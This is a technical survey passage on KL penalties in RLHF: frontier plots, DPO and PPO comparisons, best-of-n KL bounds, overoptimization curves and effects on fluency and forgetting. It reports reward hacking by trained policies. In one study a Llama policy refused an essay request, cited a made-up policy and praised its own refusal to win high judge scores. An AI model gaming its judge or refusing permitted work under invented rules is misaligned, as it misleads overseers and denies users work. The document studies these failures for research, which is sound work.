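A researcher trains each method several times, varying β or whatever setting controls how far the policy moves from the reference, and saves checkpoints during each run. The researcher then samples responses to held-out prompts from each checkpoint and plots the checkpoint's average reward against its average sequence-level KL from the reference.

The frontier is the upper envelope of these points. Suppose one method's checkpoints have rewards of 0.9 at 2 nats, 1.3 at 4 nats, 1.2 at 5 nats and 1.6 at 8 nats. The checkpoint at 5 nats is not on the frontier, because the one at 4 nats has a higher reward and a lower KL.

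Comparing methods by their best checkpoints favors methods with more checkpoints. If ten checkpoints near the same KL all have a true reward of 1, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the highest measurement will be about 1.15 on average. With 40 checkpoints it will be about 1.22. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoints on one set of prompts and measuring their reward and KL on another. Differences between training runs are a separate source of noise, and measuring them requires training with several seeds.

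### The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues designed an experiment that served as a template for later comparisons. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and then trained it to continue the opening of a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labeled the preference pairs, so the researchers could measure exactly what the methods were supposed to maximize.

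The researchers made 22 training runs. The PPO runs used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The other runs used two simpler methods, fine-tuning on the preferred responses and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Every 100 steps until convergence, the researchers measured the average true reward and sequence-level KL on test prompts.

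DPO had the highest reward at every KL. It beat even the versions of PPO that trained on the true reward, one of which the researchers had tuned further, so errors in a learned reward model can't fully explain why PPO got less reward at the same KL. Since DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy in theory, PPO most likely ended further from it. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' earlier finding that PPO stayed well below the estimated optimum unless it trained for longer.

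Summarization and dialogue had no known reward, and the researchers reported win rates without KLs. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature. These figures don't show whether DPO produced better summaries at the same KL or just moved further from the reference model.

### Later comparisons of DPO and PPO

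Later experiments suggest that the source of the training responses matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training with the IPO loss. The offline version used a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better response in each pair.

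They tested both versions on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. A separate "gold" preference model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline. On all four datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak win rate was also higher. They pooled offline results from many settings but used only one group of settings for online training, so the online advantage didn't come from more tuning.

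The variety and quality of the offline responses didn't convincingly explain the gap, but offline training improved when the responses came from a model close to the starting policy. This may help explain DPO's strong result on sentiment, because the standard DPO recipe samples its training responses from the reference model.

He and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more directly, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's best checkpoint to the initial model:

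| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed dataset | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| DPO, online | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

PPO did better on average than DPO with a fixed dataset, but worse than online DPO. These results compare finished models whose KLs may have been quite different, so they don't show which method gets more reward at the same KL. Together with the online–offline comparison, they give little reason to expect DPO's advantage on sentiment to hold in general.

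Comparing methods at equal β can be misleading too. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, tested six offline losses on summarization, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC. They swept β and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The six curves of win rate against KL were similar, with peaks at about the same height and KL. But the squared loss used in IPO peaked at a β of about 1, while most of the others peaked at around 10. When β was large, the squared loss also kept the policy closer to the reference than most of the others did. Comparing the losses at equal β would have made some look better than others because the same β constrains the policy more under some losses.

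### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n is a convenient baseline because it doesn't require training the policy and has only one setting, n. Its KL is hard to estimate from samples because the probability that best-of-n returns a given response depends on the rewards of all the other responses. Researchers usually calculate the KL from a formula instead.

To derive the formula, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's samples that have a lower reward. If there are no ties and every individual response is rare, the ranks of the reference's samples are spread evenly, with a density of 1. All n draws have ranks below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the best draw has density n·u^(n−1). This is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference. The KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n's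 outputs:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The reward's scale and shape don't matter because best-of-n uses only the order of the responses. Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single sample from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because without ties, each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best.

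The last two columns below assume a Gaussian reward and give gains in standard deviations. The final column gives the square-root limit on the gain of any policy at that KL.

| n | KL (nats) | Maximum win rate | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

In these cases, best-of-n achieves 92% to 94% of the highest possible gain. Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n's win rates were very close to optimal in a small example with three responses. So if a trained policy's reward is far below that of best-of-n at the same KL, the policy is probably far from the optimum for the reward it was trained on.

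Best-of-n sampling is a practical baseline only at low KL. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion.

### When the formula overstates the KL

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the reference gives two responses equal probability, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse response with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

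The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most

2n(n − 1)·δ

With δ at one in a million, this is 0.008 nats for n = 64. For n = 1,000 it is 2 nats, which is too large to guarantee much. Long responses usually have far smaller probabilities, so the formula should work well for them, but it works poorly for questions with short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

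Ties can cause the same problem even when every response is rare. Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to half of the reference's responses and 0 to the rest, and best-of-n picks at random among the correct responses it has drawn. The KL again can't exceed 0.69 nats, because best-of-n leaves the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged. The formula is therefore unreliable for verifiable rewards with only two values.

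Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n selects. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, it is

q · ( log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/ε )

If the selected response has a probability of 1% and n is 1,000, the estimate is 4.6 nats, while the original formula gives 5.9. The estimate never exceeds the original formula's value. The researchers conjecture that its average is still an upper bound on the true KL, and the results of tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this.

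Overstating the KL places best-of-n too far to the right on a plot of reward against KL, so its true curve is at least as good as the curve in papers that use the formula.

### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with PPO on the kind of prompts used for InstructGPT. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

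PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach the point where further optimization reduced it. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

They explain that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. For example, suppose the reference begins its responses with either of two greetings equally often, and training happens to make the policy always use the first. This adds 0.69 nats of KL even if the reward model scores both greetings equally. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than the KL of best-of-1,000. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behavior while adding little KL.

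The frontier still shows how much reward a method delivers at a given distance from the reference, but not how strongly the method has optimized against the reward model. To compare that, Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. A developer who looked only at KL efficiency would have preferred best-of-n despite PPO's higher peak.

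### The vertical axis

Plotting proxy reward against KL shows how well each method optimizes the proxy, but it can hide reward hacking. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward. Showing which model is better requires the gold reward, or judgments from people or from a model not used in training.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports very similar frontiers of reward-model score against KL for PPO and its own algorithm, KLQ, with differences that appeared to be mostly noise. Yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient tested, on both summarization and dialogue. The reward model may have missed a real difference in quality, but the evidence is weak because each comparison used only 32 prompts and the confidence intervals were wide.

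In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue for using win rate. They require an evaluation to rank individual responses as the preference data does and to weight them by how often the model produces them. They prove that only win rate against a chosen opponent, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Average reward qualifies if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under that model, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real preferences needn't follow this pattern.

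A drawback of win rates is that they level off near 100%. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-1,000 raises the maximum win rate against the reference by less than 6 percentage points but nearly doubles the gain in a Gaussian reward. Such differences are easier to see against a stronger opponent.

### The horizontal axis

Sequence-level KL is summed over tokens, so a method that produces longer responses tends to have a higher KL. Dividing by length can make the KL of longer responses look too low. For example, if a policy adds 100 tokens of padding to a 100-token response and generates the padding exactly as the reference would, its total KL stays the same but its KL per token is halved. Plots should therefore use sequence-level KL and report the average response length beside it.

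Errors in estimating KL can also distort a frontier, because checkpoints whose KL is underestimated are more likely to land on the upper envelope. In the film-review test by Amini and colleagues, k3 estimates of KL were about 7% too low on average. If reward grows with the square root of KL, an error of that size makes a method's reward look about 4% higher than it should at the estimated KL. Using the full-vocabulary estimate for every method reduces the problem.

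Noise from training can be larger than noise from measurement. Zhang and Ranganath found that a run's success in optimizing its objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend using several seeds for methods that optimize win rate, including RLHF. With only one run per setting, an apparent difference between methods may be due to chance variation between runs.

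Finally, the KL values on a plot are comparable only if they are all measured from the same model. The published frontier for DAR doesn't meet this condition, because it plots DAR's mixed penalty alongside the other methods' KL from the initial model. The same problem arises when two methods start from different SFT models and each one's KL is measured from its own.

### What a fair frontier plot must state

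- **Reference and prompts:** the model from which every KL is measured, and the held-out prompts used for all methods.
- **Reward:** whether the vertical axis shows the proxy reward, the gold reward or a win rate. A win rate also needs a named judge and opponent.
- **KL:** its direction and units, whether it covers whole responses, and how the researchers estimated it. Best-of-n points that come from the formula need a label saying that their KL is an upper bound.
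- **Sampling:** the temperature, the length limit and the average response length. The reward and KL must come from the same sampling settings, because a model that always picks its most probable token is a different policy from the same model at a temperature of 1.
- **Search effort:** the settings, seeds and checkpoints tried for each method, and whether the researchers chose the frontier points on separate prompts.
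- **Computation:** the cost of training and of generating a response. Best-of-64 generates 64 responses for each one it returns, a cost that KL doesn't capture.

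## Does the penalty slow reward hacking?

A KL penalty could protect against reward hacking in two ways. It could delay hacking, so that after the same number of training steps a penalized policy has lost less gold reward than an unpenalized one. It could also improve the frontier, so that a penalized policy has a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL from the reference. If the penalty only makes the policy move more slowly along the same frontier, a developer could get an equally good model by training without it and stopping sooner.

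### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work on this question copies. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model from InstructGPT instead. In every pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had no noise. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They shifted all scores so that the SFT model averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

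One of their examples shows what a weak proxy can reward. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and the best of 30,000 responses to this one had a good gold score again. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL, they fitted

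best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

Here, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly hacking lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right very close to the reference model.

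For PPO, one value of a fitted every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in b matter a lot, because the PPO curve peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4 nats. If b is a third lower, it peaks at 2.46, at 55 nats. The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

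The PPO formula also gives the cost of missing the peak. At x times the peak's distance, the gold reward is x·(1 − log x) times its highest value:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% |

Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that stops halfway to the peak keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one that takes twice as many steps as the peak requires keeps 61%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses less by stopping early than by stopping late.

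### The coefficient sweep

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty coefficients. With the larger coefficients, the KL stopped growing partway through the run and the gold reward leveled off with it. But the coefficient didn't change how much gold reward the policy got at a given KL. They concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping. This supports the claim that the penalty delays reward hacking, but contradicts the claim that it improves the gold reward achievable at a given KL.

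The penalty still raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two rewards, so the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

Even if the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, it can be more convenient, because a policy that has settled at some KL stays there and the choice of checkpoint matters less. But developers still need a trustworthy measure of quality, since choosing β well takes the same gold measurements as choosing when to stop.

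Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also point out that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the reference. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Hacking at every coefficient

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether the penalty even delays reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then used GRPO to train policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually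 earned the maximum of 9 from them, while the gold judge's scores for those policies fell.

To test the penalty, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, and set the KL coefficient to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in much the same way at every setting. They consider this consistent with the earlier finding, but it is a more negative result, because in the 2022 sweep a strong penalty at least stopped the policy from moving further. They don't report the KL that each run reached, so gold reward can't be compared at equal KL.

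The coefficients may have been too small. With GRPO's rescaled rewards, the optimal policy for a Gaussian reward is about 50 nats from the reference at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.05, and both distances may be well past the point where hacking begins. The rescaling could also have weakened the penalty during training. Once nearly every response scores close to 9, the scores within a group differ very little, and GRPO magnifies the remaining differences. If the scores' standard deviation shrinks from 1 point to 0.1, each point counts ten times as much relative to the KL penalty at the same β.

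Using a larger judge generally delayed the hacking and raised the peak gold score, but every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was hacking severely by the end.

### A higher peak on AlpacaFarm

Ackermann and colleagues found a clear benefit from the penalty on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled pairs of responses, a reward model learned from the labels, and GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the trained policies' responses with the dataset's reference responses. The win rates were as follows:

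| Qwen 2.5 policy | SFT only | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points. Early stopping can't easily explain this gain, because the researchers used win rate during training to stop every run early, including those without a penalty. If the gold reward depended only on KL, penalized and unpenalized runs would pass through the same peak, and their best checkpoints would be equally good. Unless the unpenalized runs moved so fast that no checkpoint fell near the peak, the penalty must have produced better policies rather than just slowing the runs down.

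Some of the gain may come from tuning. For the two smaller models, the researchers tried five KL coefficients and kept the best, but a run without a penalty has no coefficient to tune. If results vary by 2 points from run to run, keeping the best of five would add about 2.3 points even if the coefficient had no effect. For the largest model, they tried only two coefficients, which would add about 1.1 points, far less than the 8.6-point difference.

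#### Penalizing the gradient instead

Gradient regularization did even better, without any KL penalty. It favors flat optima by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. A reward peak that curves ten times as sharply as another has a squared gradient 100 times as large at the same distance from the top.

Calculating this term exactly would be expensive, so the method estimates it with a second gradient. It computes the gradient g₁ of the training loss, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient g₂ at the new position using the same responses. The policy then updates with

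g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε

where ε is the size of the shift, 0.001 in these experiments, and γ sets the strength of the regularization. In their experiments on competition mathematics, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% slower.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points for each of the smaller models and by 6.4 points for the largest. The researchers tried only one value of γ for the largest model. Across the three repeats of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, the advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better.

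### What might reconcile the results

The three experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| Source | Updates per batch | Gold reward | Result of adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Several, with PPO's limit | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Same gold reward at the same KL |
| Liu and colleagues | Four, with PPO's limit | gpt-oss-120b | Similar hacking at every coefficient |
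| Ackermann and colleagues | One | Win rate judged by GPT-4.1 Nano | Higher peak |

The limit on updates is a plausible explanation. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the samples always came from the current policy and the limit never took effect. Only the KL penalty restrained the policy. In the other two experiments, the penalty was added to a limit that already slowed the policy. No experiment has varied the two separately, so this remains a guess.

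Reward-model quality probably matters as well. On AlpacaFarm, the penalty accounted for all of the smallest model's improvement over SFT, 5.9 of the middle model's 7.0-point gain, and 8.6 of the largest model's 26.5-point gain. Each reward model started from the SFT model of the same size, and the two smaller ones needed about 86,000 comparisons, twice as many as the largest, to become accurate enough to use. These results are consistent with the penalty helping most when the reward model is poor. Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient with only one proxy reward model, one of their larger ones, so they might have seen a benefit with a weaker one.

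However, a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization. Every policy fooled the 14-billion-parameter judge, although that judge had agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b beforehand, scoring 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

The gold reward may also be misleading. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold and proxy reward models may share errors, since both are the same kind of model. If the main benefit of the penalty is more natural text, the scores of a gold model that is also unreliable on strange text might not reflect that benefit. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training labels and the final evaluations, so a policy that learned to exploit its biases would look better on both. None of the three experiments had people judge the results.

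Liu and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem. They also trained judges to reason before scoring, using gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning as training data. When policies were trained against these judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly at first, then very quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The Llama policy had learned a trick, which it used in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, for instance, it refused, cited a made-up policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal.

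The trick worked even though the judges' instructions warned about responses written to manipulate the score. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty. If a penalty had prevented the trick, it would have lowered the gold score and therefore looked harmful.

### The wrong objective in a smaller region

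A more basic objection is that the penalty does not fix the faulty reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping the policy near its reference can suppress valuable improvements and hides the question of what the policy should be optimizing.

In the earlier example with four responses, no choice of β gives a gold reward above about 0.82. If the developer instead corrected the hack's score to 0, the policy at β = 0.5 would have a gold reward of 1.56.

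The usual reply is that the reward model makes smaller errors near the reference, where its training data came from. Wang and colleagues give an inequality that makes this precise. For any positive λ,

average error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL + log E[exp(λ · error)] )

where "error" is the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, and the average E is over the reference's responses. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so a limit on KL limits the average error too.

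How much protection this gives depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 3 points on 1% of the reference's responses and exactly right on the rest, so the average error under the reference is 0.03. With the best choice of λ, the bound rises to 0.24 at a KL of 0.1 nats, 1.07 at 1 nat and 3 at 4.6 nats. At 4.6 nats, the policy could be producing only misjudged responses. Most training runs go far beyond that, and heavy-tailed errors would allow severe hacking at an even smaller KL.

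Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the proxy reward. One is noise that is present everywhere. If the gold reward and the noise are independent Gaussians with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is real and half is noise, however far the policy has moved. The proxy then overstates progress, but the gold reward still rises. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must get worse as responses become less like its training data, for example by continuing to reward length after longer answers have stopped being better. Staying near the reference helps with this second kind of error but can't remove the noise.

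### Improving the reward instead

Instead of adding a penalty, one can try to correct the reward or use it more cautiously. A larger reward model lowers b in the curves above, which gives a higher peak further from the reference. In Gao and colleagues' tests, more preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

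Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, cite two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced hacking. But when Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, ensembles did worse than a single proxy. The gold reward peaked at 1.27 with GRPO and a single proxy, 0.94 with the average of five reward models, and 1.00 when they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the five. The five were built from smaller language models than the single proxy was, so the comparison doesn't show that ensembles of equally good models fail.

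The paper's own method reached 1.43. It adds a bonus for responses that score well but that the policy seldom produces. This spreads probability over several high-scoring responses, in case the top score is a mistake. The bonus grows with KL, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. The objective doesn't penalize KL directly. The gold reward peaked at 32 nats, compared with 39 for GRPO. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so they don't show whether the method would beat a well-tuned penalty.

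Miao and colleagues keep a penalty but change how it measures distance. They agree that a KL penalty can reduce hacking significantly, but argue that constraining each token's probability restricts the policy too much. Their reward model compresses each response into an internal representation meant to keep only what matters for preferences. Hacked responses tend to lie far from the SFT model's responses in this representation, and the penalty uses that distance. A response could therefore be worded very differently from the SFT model's responses without a large penalty.

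Fresh labels on the current policy's samples deal most directly with unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run into k equal stages, with a new reward model at the start of each. If every stage follows the same PPO curve, the gold reward after a total distance d is

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, refreshing the labels once, halfway to the original peak, would raise the gold reward at that peak from 1.36 to 2.30. The extra term contains b but not a, so fresh labels counteract the decline on unfamiliar responses without reducing the effect of noise. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. It must fail when the stages become very short, because the PPO formula is not valid near zero.

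## Effects on fluency, legibility and retained skills

The most visible effect of the KL penalty is on the text itself, and reward curves may not show it. When Ziegler and colleagues used their sentiment classifier as the reward without a penalty, the model continued three unrelated passages, twice each, with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its samples had an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.97% that the text is positive.

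Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus that had a target of 30 nats made the gibberish more varied but no more sensible. One recurring fragment was "Love this ride instantly tightly". A policy can reach 30 nats by choosing evenly among three or four tokens at each of 24 positions, and the bonus is the same whether or not those tokens make sense.

The KL penalty does depend on how probable the text is under the reference model, because it adds up the log ratio of every token. Suppose the policy always writes the 11 tokens quoted above and the reference gives each of them a probability of one in 10,000. Each token then adds 9.2 nats, for a total of 101. At β = 0.1, the penalty would deduct about 10 points, more than the classifier's whole score.

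### A few broken words in a fluent response

A limit on the total KL still leaves room for isolated nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for positive continuations. A policy can reach that by making each of 24 tokens about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference, or by leaving 23 tokens alone and always inserting one that the reference would choose once in 22,000 times. In longer responses, a nonsense word is even harder to detect from the KL per token. One that adds 12 nats to a 1,000-token response raises the KL per token by only 0.012 nats.

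Some researchers therefore treat fluency as a separate requirement. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a model for red-teaming, which means writing prompts that provoke harmful responses so that developers can fix the weakness. The toxicity classifier that supplied the reward sometimes gave gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3, enough for training to get stuck producing it. To prevent this, they average the log probabilities of the k tokens in each prompt that are least likely under the reference model, and set the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold.

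Two invented prompts show why they looked only at the least likely tokens:

| Prompt | Tokens | Total log probability | Average | Average of the 3 least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent except for three nonsense tokens | 50 | −136 | −2.7 | −14 |
| Fluent throughout | 80 | −160 | −2.0 | −6 |

A threshold of −150 on the total accepts the broken prompt and rejects the fluent one because the fluent one is longer. A threshold of −3 on the overall average accepts both. Only the last column separates them, for example with a threshold of −10. Averaging over several tokens also allows a prompt to contain a single rare name without being rejected.

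Kwon and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives. The usual reference penalty multiplies the reward by the reference's probability for the prompt, which gives a target of the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The table shows how many distinct successful prompts they found among 1,024 samples, using an existing training objective and their own:

| Constraint | Existing objective | New objective |
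|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reference penalty | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the total log probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Both thresholds beat the reference penalty by a wide margin, probably because they leave the policy free to choose among all prompts that pass. Looking only at the least likely tokens clearly helps with the new objective but makes a negligible difference with the existing one. These counts measure successful attacks, and nobody rated the prompts' fluency. A threshold also doesn't limit how far the policy moves within fluent text, so it can't serve the penalty's other functions.

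### Fluent text that still went wrong

Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarizers on 60,000 human comparisons, with a fixed KL coefficient. The models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", although they had hoped for summaries in the model's own words. Whole copied sentences made up 71% of the output for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, but the models skipped irrelevant openings, such as greetings.

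Labelers preferred these summaries to the datasets' human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had asked labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They also suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

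The penalty did little to discourage copying because the reference model already copied sometimes. Training raised the share of the model's news summaries that began with the article's first three words from 10.4% to 77.6%. That change requires only about 1.25 nats of KL, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.12 standard deviations of reward. Starting reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on human summaries reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% and 30%, but then only 11 and 20 of the 30 summaries were accurate.

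### Restoring skills with pretraining text

Training can also damage skills that the reward doesn't measure, as InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores showed. A much larger β didn't restore them, but the separate term for pretraining text largely did. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning sample and gave the term a weight of 27.8. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

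| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | With pretraining text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The difference probably arises because the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on the policy's responses to training prompts, which were mostly customers' instructions. The weights can change in ways that barely affect those responses but make translation worse. Pretraining documents cover a much wider range of text, so the added pretraining term penalizes more of this damage.

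Adding pretraining text had little effect on labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time. It also undid some improvements. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true and informative answers rose from 19% to 52% with PPO, but only to 29% with pretraining text added. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 75% with PPO and 69% with pretraining text added. Training a model to stay close to human-written text may also make it repeat the misconceptions in that text.

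### Does KL predict forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during training on a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL from the starting model predicts it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, the GRPO models, which were trained without an explicit KL penalty, kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost many of theirs.

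To find out what determined forgetting, the researchers used a small image classifier that they could train to convergence many times. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They then modeled forgetting on the clothing task as a quadratic function of each of several measures of change. Forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance. Reverse KL explained 93%, and no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58%.

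The 96% figure, which Lambert also quotes, is for this small classifier. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by constructing training labels that were always correct but kept the classifier as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

"RL's Razor" attributes the low KL of reinforcement learning to training on the policy's own samples. It proves that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to whichever always-correct policy has the lowest KL from the starting model. However, the proof is about reverse KL, while the paper's best predictor of forgetting is forward KL. The paper also does not explain why movement on one task should damage performance on others.

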